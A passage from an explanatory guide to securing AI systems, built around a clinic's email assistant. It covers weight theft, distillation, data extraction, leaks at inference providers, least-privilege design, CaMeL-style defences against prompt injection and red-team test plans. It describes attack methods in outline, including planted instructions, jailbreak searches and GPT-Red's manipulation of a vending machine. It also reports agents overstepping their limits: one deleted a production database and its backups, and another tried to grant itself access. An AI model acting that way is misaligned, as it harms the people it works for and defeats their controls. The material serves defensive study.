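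A copy of the model also lets an attacker test attacks in private. Someone who wants to trick the clinic assistant by email normally has to send every attempt to the practice, where it leaves a trace. With a copy, they can try a hundred thousand wordings at home and send only the best one. The researchers who put stickers on road signs had no copy of the cars' software, and most of their attacks failed.

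The weights may also contain personal data. If the developer fine-tuned the assistant on patients' letters, for example, a thief can prompt the stolen copy indefinitely to try to extract details from them.

The main argument against spending heavily on protection is that free models are nearly as good as the protected ones. The clinic assistant is built on a published model, so most of what a thief would take is already public, and attackers can practice their attacks on the public version. As with guardrails, the argument is much weaker for an ability that only the newest hosted models have. It doesn't apply to the patients' letters, which no public model contains.

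### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the framework that developers most often cite. They identified 38 ways to steal weights. According to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, these fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Attackers can also go through suppliers, gain physical access to the machines, or bribe or threaten employees.

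Nevo and colleagues then defined five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
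| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale helps because calling a laboratory "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. A laboratory could withstand every attacker in the first three rows and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

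Many of the recommended measures limit who can access the weights and how quickly data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy it in about 17 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives someone time to notice. But the model's computers can't be cut off from the network completely, because the model has to answer its users. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND doubted whether current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

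Limiting traffic doesn't protect documents, which are far smaller than model weights. Ding Linwei, a Google engineer, moved more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets to his personal cloud account. A court convicted him in January 2026 and in September sentenced him to a year in jail, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. He didn't take weights, but the case shows how much an employee can remove over time. In a later report on such "algorithmic insights", RAND identifies 44 ways to steal them and considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

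### What developers claim to meet

Developers have mostly described their security in their own terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had adopted its "ASL-3" security standard, which aims to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. The standard did not cover states or sophisticated insiders, so it was less demanding than RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels in its safety framework for models with certain dangerous abilities, but it adopted only the principles behind the levels and not RAND's lists of concrete measures, which outsiders could check most easily.

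Neither document is an outside audit. RAND, which devised the scale, writes only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels, so a customer has little chance of knowing whether a particular developer does. Secrecy is partly justified, since a published list of defences would help a thief. But an independent tester could publish the level tested, the date and the result without revealing details of the defences.

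### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without getting near its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts x to a strong "teacher" model, collects its answers y, and adjusts the parameters θ of a "student" model to

minimise the average of −ln P_θ(y | x),

which makes the teacher's answers as probable as possible. This is ordinary training on text that another model wrote. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when they do it covertly to somebody else's.

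In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba's operators allegedly added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another.

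These are one company's figures about its competitors. Lawfare describes an earlier letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later count was 1.6 million a day, so either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025", which can't be right, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a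 common practice. According to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation isn't illegal in itself and can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. But the ministry's defence that distillation is common doesn't cover the use of stolen credit cards and false identities.

For everybody else, the main concern is that the student learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation could help a student develop dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says that Chinese companies tend to publish their weights, which would make such abilities available to anyone. It adds that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese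 model, came from distillation. If much of it did, the open models that make weight theft seem pointless are partly a product of copying.

The three agencies advise developers to look for accounts with unusual usage, to share what they find, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. The last suggestion worries me because it could also affect legitimate customers, such as a clinic whose requests go through the same reseller as a copier's. If the developer mistakes the clinic for a copier, the clinic's patients could get deliberately worsened answers without anyone there knowing.

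### Personal data in the training set

According to the survey in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attackers who could only query language models recovered hundreds of memorised passages, some rare and sensitive. Later work found that more text can be extracted when models are larger and when passages appear more often in the training data.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of one book, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These results show that a commercial model's guardrails may fail to stop it from reproducing text it has memorised. They don't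 mean that a model would reproduce a letter that appeared once in its training data, because famous books appear all over the web.

Even if a model never repeats a record, an attacker may be able to work out whether that record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a clinic trained a model only on the notes of its HIV patients, knowing that a man's notes were included reveals his diagnosis. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record, then compares this with the results from similar models, some trained on the record and some not. An unusually good prediction suggests that the record was included.

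In 2025 Hayes and colleagues ran a strong version of this attack on language models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record higher than a random outside record, stayed below 0.7. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The attack therefore gives weak evidence that any one person's record was in the training data. But the AUC is an average, and an unusual record can be much easier to recognise than a typical one.

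### Personal data in conversations

For most operators, stored conversations are the more immediate problem, because they contain recent text that a thief can read without having to extract it from a model. Many small developers also send their prompts through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many companies that run models.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at Dragos, a security company, tested what happens to those prompts by sending two million that contained planted secrets. Each secret was a unique web address or a fake login for an empty cloud account, so any use of it showed that somebody had read the prompt. The test ran from July to November 2026 and exposed breaches at at least three providers. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves in the worst case took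 a couple of hundred fake logins, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems and were almost certainly copied too.

Some providers also ignored "zero data retention", a setting under which they shouldn't routinely store prompts after answering them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter said that its own systems weren't breached. The test gives only a minimum count of thefts, because it can't detect a thief who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone.

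ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* describes failures that three providers disclosed. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential that let an outsider download stored prompts. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests. Novita mistakenly sent some requests to another company for more than five months. ENTER.CO identifies these as the three providers that OpenRouter removed, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed providers.

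Distillation can also expose conversations. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's. In one request, a user uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, so footage of someone uninvolved in the exchange reached a company on another continent.

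Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. In November 2025 McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these patterns to guess a conversation's topic. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about money laundering and tested them on 28 models. In a simulation with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every sensitive one, the attack on many of the models flagged 5% to 20% of the sensitive conversations and none of the ordinary ones. An internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi could look for questions about abortion in the same way. Developers can obscure the patterns, but not entirely remove them, by adding random padding or sending words in batches.

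### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training process produces. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training process, and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the record can affect the result. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

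Suppose an insurer will reject a woman if the finished model behaves in a certain way, and there is a 1% chance that it will behave that way if her record isn't in the training data. If we ignore δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. When ε is 2, the limit is 7.4%. When ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit is too high to be useful. The same guarantee limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her record was included can become at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, and 88% sure when ε is 2.

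To train a model with differential privacy, developers calculate how each example would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed size down to that size, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but it also hides some of what the model was supposed to learn.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much capability a model can lose in exchange for a privacy guarantee. It has a billion parameters and guarantees ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in ten billion, but Google judged it roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. If a patient's history is spread over ten sequences, the guaranteed ε for the patient rises to 20, which is no real protection. A clinic would need a guarantee for each patient, which would require more noise.

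### What to do first

The practice should start by collecting less data, because no other measure protects against so many leaks at once. The assistant doesn't need a family history to book an appointment, and if it never loads details of the sister's illness, those details can't leak from it through theft, a careless supplier or a planted instruction.

Next, the practice should store less data. At 400 messages a day, keeping logs for 30 days instead of a year reduces the number of stored messages from 146,000 to 12,000. But staff need records to investigate mistakes, and Anthropic argues that developers need some retained data to detect misuse. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text of messages quickly and keep a longer record of what the assistant sent and to whom.

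Separating access limits what an intruder can reach with one stolen password. The receptionist's login shouldn't open the conversation log, and a developer's code repository shouldn't contain a key to stored prompts, as Together AI's apparently did. Encryption, the next step, protects a stolen disk or an intercepted message, but the model has to read unencrypted text, so encrypted storage wouldn't have stopped the intruder on Phala's server. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a similar warning that "a privacy flag doesn’t help when the attacker is already inside".

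Privacy-preserving training comes last because it protects only the training data and makes the model worse. The practice can avoid needing it by not training on patients' records and instead letting the assistant look up the one record each task requires. A hospital that has to train on patients' records, for instance to detect a rare disease, has a better reason to accept the loss in quality. It should ask the developer what ε is and whether the guarantee covers all of a patient's data or only a fragment of the notes.

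## Limiting the harm a misled or faulty system can do

Filters, signatures and careful storage will not stop every attack, and the clinic assistant will also make mistakes without being attacked. How much harm results depends on what the assistant can do. The American agencies that published incident practices in October 2026 want developers to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review.

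An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* recounts how a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in April 2026 after running into a mismatched credential. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a milder case from a company's tests. The agent was supposed to file requests for access to other people's dashboards. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried within seconds to grant the access itself.

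### Least privilege and separate identities

At the practice, least privilege starts with the records database, which can restrict the assistant to the record of the patient who wrote in. Instructing the assistant to open only that record is weaker protection, because planted text can override an instruction. If the database enforces the rule, a hijacked assistant that requests 10,000 records will still get only one. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports similar advice from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They want companies to remove anything the user isn't cleared to see before the results reach the model, and to refuse every tool call that no rule expressly allows.

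Many agents lack even basic restrictions. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four weaknesses that its red team kept finding in agents it could exploit: access without authorisation, tools that ran arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing network traffic, and passwords stored as plain text. Several agents held individual employees' credentials and answered anyone on the internal network. NVIDIA's recommended remedies include its own sandbox, but the weaknesses are ordinary enough that a buyer can check for all four.

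The quickest way to give the assistant access is to lend it a receptionist's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that sharing credentials destroys accountability, because the logs can't distinguish the agent from the person. The assistant would also get everything the receptionist can reach. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax proposes that an agent always have its own identity. When it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do:

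permitted actions = (agent's permissions) ∩ (person's permissions).

The assistant doesn't have permission to prescribe, so it can't do so even when asked by a doctor who has that permission. When it answers patients' emails, it works for the practice as a whole and acts only under its own identity. Thakker also separates the right to propose a change from the right to apply it. For example, the assistant could propose a new pharmacy for a patient, but only a receptionist could save the change.

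Credentials should also expire quickly. A permanent key works for anyone who finds it. In LiteLLM's case, an attacker used a key the company had accidentally published months earlier. A key that expires after 15 minutes and works only from the assistant's own server is nearly useless to a thief. Thakker also recommends a proxy, a separate program that attaches the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. But a proxy that attaches credentials to any request will also attach them to malicious ones, and Thakker points out that neither measure stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has.

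NIST gathered much of this advice into ten tenets for agent identity on 27 October, in a post that Booth (2026) wrote with three co-authors, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the ten ask for as a group:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
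- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did.

The fourth requirement matters most against planted instructions, because a fixed rule that an email can't change decides whether a request goes through. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every tenet. Co-author Ryan Galluzzo said specialists disagree on whether to adapt or replace existing identity standards, though more favour adapting them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

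A reader who commented on NIST's August post raised the harder problem that an agent can drift from what anybody intended even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. An assistant with valid credentials and complete logs could still have sent the epileptic man's request to his old pharmacy.

### Limits, undo and human approval

Rate limits reduce the damage from whatever the permissions still allow. If the assistant can reach N records and open at most r of them an hour, and somebody notices a problem after t hours, an attacker gets at most

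min(N, r × t) records.

At one record a second, a thief would have all 10,000 records in under three hours. If access is capped at 60 records an hour and someone notices the theft after four hours, he gets 240. The assistant handles about 40 messages an hour over a ten-hour day, so the cap would rarely affect legitimate work except on Monday mornings. The cap does little against a thief who takes ten records a day for months, because t, the time before someone notices, is then very large.

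A spending limit keeps a flood of long messages from running up a large bill. But the assistant stops working once it reaches the limit, so the attacker causes an outage instead. The practice needs a warning well before that point and a person who can take over the queue.

Other damage is tolerable if somebody can undo it. The assistant can mark an appointment as cancelled instead of deleting it, and hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that staff can recall a message. Backups need separate protection, since PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Disclosing a patient's diagnosis can't be undone, so disclosure needs stricter limits than booking does.

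The usual safeguard for actions that are harmful and hard to reverse is to ask a person to approve them. NIST warns that people who get too many requests develop "consent fatigue" and click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this to attacks that send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one, which is how an intruder got into Uber in 2022.

Suppose the assistant asks a receptionist to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack. She will see an attack about once every 50 working days, among thousands of harmless requests. At ten seconds each, the approvals take 33 minutes a day, and ten seconds is hardly enough to compare a recipient with a patient's record. If the assistant asks only about the five riskiest actions, she can spend two minutes on each and still need only ten minutes a day. Checking fewer requests carefully would protect patients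 better, provided that fixed rules cover the other 195 actions.

If the assistant writes the summary that the receptionist approves, a planted instruction can make the assistant falsify it. The approval screen should therefore show the real recipient and attachment, taken directly from the mail system.

Biometric Update adds that each approval should cover one exact action and expire if unused, and that the agent must be unable to give the approval itself. Risky requests should therefore require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's steps in advance. This reduces interruptions, but it only works if nothing the agent reads later can change the plan.

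### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in June 2025 of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. EchoLeak needed all three, and the clinic assistant has them by design. Removing any one blocks this kind of theft. The practice can't stop reading patients' emails, and answering them requires some private data, so the best option is to restrict where the assistant can send replies.

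Splitting the assistant into two agents doesn't necessarily help. If one reads email and passes the text to another that can open records and send replies, the second agent still has all three capabilities. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An attacker could redirect a prescription through an agent that reads untrusted content and has the power to act, without receiving any data. Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers such attacks by treating the power to change things and the power to send data as one capability. It advises against giving an agent more than two of its three capabilities unless a person supervises the agent.

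*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that approach this in different ways.

| Design pattern | How it restricts untrusted text | Example at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | A message can lead to a cancelled appointment, but to nothing off the list |
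| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | "Send today's reminders" can't become "export the records", though planted text might change a reminder's wording |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One hostile letter in 50 can't affect how the model reads the other 49 |
| Dual model | One model has tools and never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools | The second model finds a date in an email, and the first refers to it only by a label |
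| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The assistant follows a written procedure for sending a leaflet |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text that later steps don't need | The patient's message is gone before the model writes up the search results |

Each design gives up some flexibility. An action selector is the easiest to trust, but it is the least like an assistant because it can't handle requests that nobody anticipated.

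The most developed version is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines two models with a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later proposal to extend CaMeL, describes these parts. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to send a patient the leaflet that the patient requested in an email this morning.

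1. A planning model sees the receptionist's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the email, extracts the leaflet's name, fetches the document and sends it to the patient's address on file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs the leaflet's name, a "quarantined" model without tools reads the email and returns the name.
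4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. If it makes a value c from a and b, then Sources(c) = Sources(a) ∪ Sources(b), and Readers(c) = Readers(a) ∩ Readers(b). A letter that combines a public leaflet with a private test result is therefore as private as the result.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

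Suppose the email contains planted text that gets the quarantined model to name another patient's test result. The interpreter fetches the result, which is tagged as readable only by that patient and her doctors. The recipient isn't among them, so the policy blocks the message. If the planted text had instead gotten the model to name the wrong leaflet, the policy would have let it go out, because anyone may read that leaflet.

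CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a step to the plan, and that no value reaches a tool in breach of a policy. This holds however persuasive the text is, if the interpreter and the policies are correct and the original request is honest. The guarantee is much more like that of a parameterised database query than a low attack success rate. It doesn't ensure that what the models write is true, so planted text can still produce a misleading summary of an email. The method also leaves side channels. For example, if a program makes one visible web request for each item on a private list, an observer can count the items.

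On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Losing seven percentage points seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that can leak medical records. But somebody still has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, the system asks the user for permission so often that consent fatigue returns. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as error handling make the plans hard to verify before they run. It still describes CaMeL as a useful addition to a sandbox, since a sandbox that permits email will not stop a plausible email that contains private data.

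A more basic difficulty for the practice is that CaMeL can only plan from a trusted request, and most of the assistant's work begins with an email from outside. The practice would have to write the plans itself, such as one for cancelling an appointment and one for a repeat prescription. The model would only match each message to a plan and extract the details. Messages that fit no plan would go to a receptionist.

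### Interlocks and safe states

A robot or a car can injure somebody before anyone can approve or undo its action. Designers therefore add interlocks, which are separate devices that block a dangerous movement even if the main computer commands it. They also choose a safe state for the machine to enter when something fails, such as standing still with the power off.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that its maker had relied on software for checks that hardware interlocks had performed in earlier machines. An earlier model shared some of the software faults, but its interlocks prevented the overdoses. An interlock must also sense hazards independently of the system it limits. If a delivery robot's emergency brake depends on the same vision model as its steering, a misleading sign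 could make both fail. A distance sensor wired directly to the brake would not be affected by what the sign says.

Road-vehicle standards separate accidents from attacks. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but can't handle some conditions, such as low sun shining into the camera. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they rate an attack by its damage and feasibility. The safety and security teams have to compare results because a failure that is dangerous only in a rare driving situation may get a low safety rating, even though an attacker can wait for that situation.

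In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They entered through the entertainment system, altered a chip that linked it to the car's internal network, and disabled the accelerator. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The car's controllers acted on messages from the internal network without checking where they came from, so a compromised radio could operate the brakes. Under the principle of least privilege, the radio would have had no route to the brakes. The motorway attack also put other drivers at risk.

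Moving to a safe state can injure somebody if the system misclassifies its situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic as programmed and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision often protects the passengers and the cars behind, but here it harmed the pedestrian because the software was no longer tracking her under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how they respond after a crash.

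Stopping can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that the outage caused a surge of requests. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. Those that stopped blocked other road users, and a car blocking a junction can delay an ambulance.

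Human approval failed here because requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, not because of consent fatigue. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a person. A team that is more than large enough on an ordinary day can be too small when one event affects the whole fleet, so the cars need a way to clear a junction without asking.

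### When failing safe conflicts with failing secure

When the power fails, an electric door lock can either unlock, so that people can escape a fire, or stay locked, so that a thief can't get in by cutting the power. Engineers call the first "fail safe" and the second "fail secure". Designers of an AI system face the same choice when deciding what it should do if one of its checks stops working.

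Suppose the service that confirms patients' identities goes down on a Friday afternoon. If the assistant stops forwarding prescriptions, impostors get nothing, but a patient with two tablets left may have a seizure on Monday. If it forwards every prescription, the patient gets his medicine, but an impostor who knows how to disable the service can get medicine too.

The practice can decide separately for each action. Let q be the probability that a request is malicious when the check is down, H the harm of carrying out a malicious request, and B the harm of blocking a genuine one. Blocking is better when

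qH > (1 − q)B.

For a request to send a full medical record, B is usually small, so the assistant should refuse until the service recovers, but for a request for epilepsy medicine, B may be someone's life. Ordinary traffic alone isn't enough to estimate q, because an attacker who can disable the check will send his requests while it is down. Attackers can also exploit a system that stops when something goes wrong. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which triggered the cars' safe state.

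A third option, often better than both, is to switch to a simpler system that doesn't depend on the failed part. The assistant could pass urgent requests to a duty doctor, who can telephone the patient. A car that detects an intrusion into its software at 70 mph shouldn't cut its own controls, but a separate controller could slow it down and steer it to the roadside. These fallbacks cost money even when nothing is wrong, because they have to be ready when the main system fails. The duty doctor, for example, must actually be available on a Friday evening.

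### Permissions for the clinic assistant

The table applies these measures to the practice. Restricting replies to contact details on file is the most effective measure against the worst compromise listed, because planted text can then no longer determine where records are sent. Several of the measures slow the assistant down or send work back to the receptionists, and a practice that won't accept the delays and extra work should give the assistant fewer jobs.

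| Restriction | Harm it removes | What can still happen | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only the record of the patient concerned, without family history | Bulk theft of records, and leaks about relatives | A leak from that one record | Staff answer questions that involve a whole family |
| Sends replies only to contact details on file, which it can't change | Planted text or a former partner getting records sent to a new address | Someone reads the patient's own mailbox | Patients with a new address have to telephone |
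| Can propose a new pharmacy, but a receptionist confirms it by telephone before saving it | Most impostors redirecting medicine | An old pharmacy stays on file because nobody asks for a change | A telephone call for each change |
| Forwards repeats only to a pharmacy that confirms the patient is a current customer | Medicine waiting unnoticed at the wrong pharmacy | The pharmacy confirms by mistake | Some requests take longer |
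| Can't create bills or payment requests | False bills sent from the practice's own account | Criminals send fake bills from elsewhere | Staff do all the billing |
| Opens at most 60 records an hour, and holds outgoing mail for ten minutes | Rapid mass disclosure, and mistakes that staff spot at once | Slow theft, and mistakes that nobody spots in time | Backlogs on busy mornings, and no instant replies |
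| Uses its own 15-minute credentials, which work only from its server | A thief using a stolen key elsewhere | A hijacked assistant misuses its remaining permissions | More set-up, and an outage if the credential service fails |
| Passes urgent medicine requests to a duty doctor when a check fails | Patients going without medicine because of an outage | The doctor misses the alert | Somebody has to be on call |

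## Testing resistance to attack

The restrictions on the clinic assistant are meant to prevent, for example, planted text from controlling where a record goes. Testing whether they work requires attacking the assistant before a criminal does. This is called red-teaming, and people or programs can play the attacker. It produces percentages that look like ordinary error rates but mean something different.

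### Ordinary tests and attack tests

To test the assistant in ordinary use, its developer runs a representative sample of patients' messages through it and counts the mistakes. If it sends one request in 2,000 to the wrong pharmacy, the practice can expect about the same rate next month, provided the messages resemble the sample. But an attacker tries to cause the worst failure he can, using wording that no patient would send, so even a perfect score on ordinary messages gives almost no information about how the assistant will handle an attack.

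An assistant that passes an attack test may still be unsafe in ordinary use. A red team could spend a month trying and failing to steal a record without discovering that the man with epilepsy has an old pharmacy on file, because his accident involves no attacker. An assistant could also resist every attack by refusing every request, so testers should mix genuine tasks with the attacks and report how many of those tasks it completed.

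### The test plan

A test result means little unless the testers have written down what the attacker wants, what he can reach and how much he can spend. A test plan for the compromise the practice ranked highest might look like this.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant send any part of a patient's record to somebody with no right to it |
| Access | Can email the practice and read the replies |
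| Knowledge | The model, its standing instructions and every filter |
| Budget | 300 emails, a skilled tester for five days and £2,000 of computing |
| Success | The mail log shows record data going to the wrong recipient |
| System | A sealed copy of the whole assistant, with its real permissions and invented patients |

The attacker in this plan knows more about the system's defences than most fraudsters would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. Real attackers can often work those details out, and a defence that relies on attackers not knowing them may fail without warning.

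It is harder to decide how much computing to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a great deal, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. If a cluster of ordinary chips can beat it in 24 hours, they don't consider it secure in the way that encryption is. But a clinic may reasonably care how much an attack costs, since a fraudster with thousands of targets will skip one that is expensive to attack.

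*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test that measures a model's resistance to attack by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. FAR.AI describes its standard as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it covers only techniques that are already public, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

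The plan measures success from the mail log because Nasr and colleagues found that AI models are unreliable judges. An attack can fool the judge as well as the system under test, which makes the count of successes wrong.

Testers should also record every case in which the assistant obeys planted text but the mail system blocks the resulting message. The assistant has still been compromised, and the next such message will leak a record if somebody relaxes the mail rule.

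Testing the whole system matters because the damage an attack can do depends on what the model is connected to. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, against an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the machine to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. Testing only the vending machine's model could have shown that it followed hostile instructions, but not that it was able to cancel other customers' orders.

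The plan specifies a sealed copy of the assistant because a red team working on the live one could send a real patient's record to a stranger. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, takes similar care. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company builds simulated environments, has people try to break out of them and watches what the agents do. It also bans contestants who ignore an agent that has started doing things it shouldn't.

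### Known attacks, then new ones

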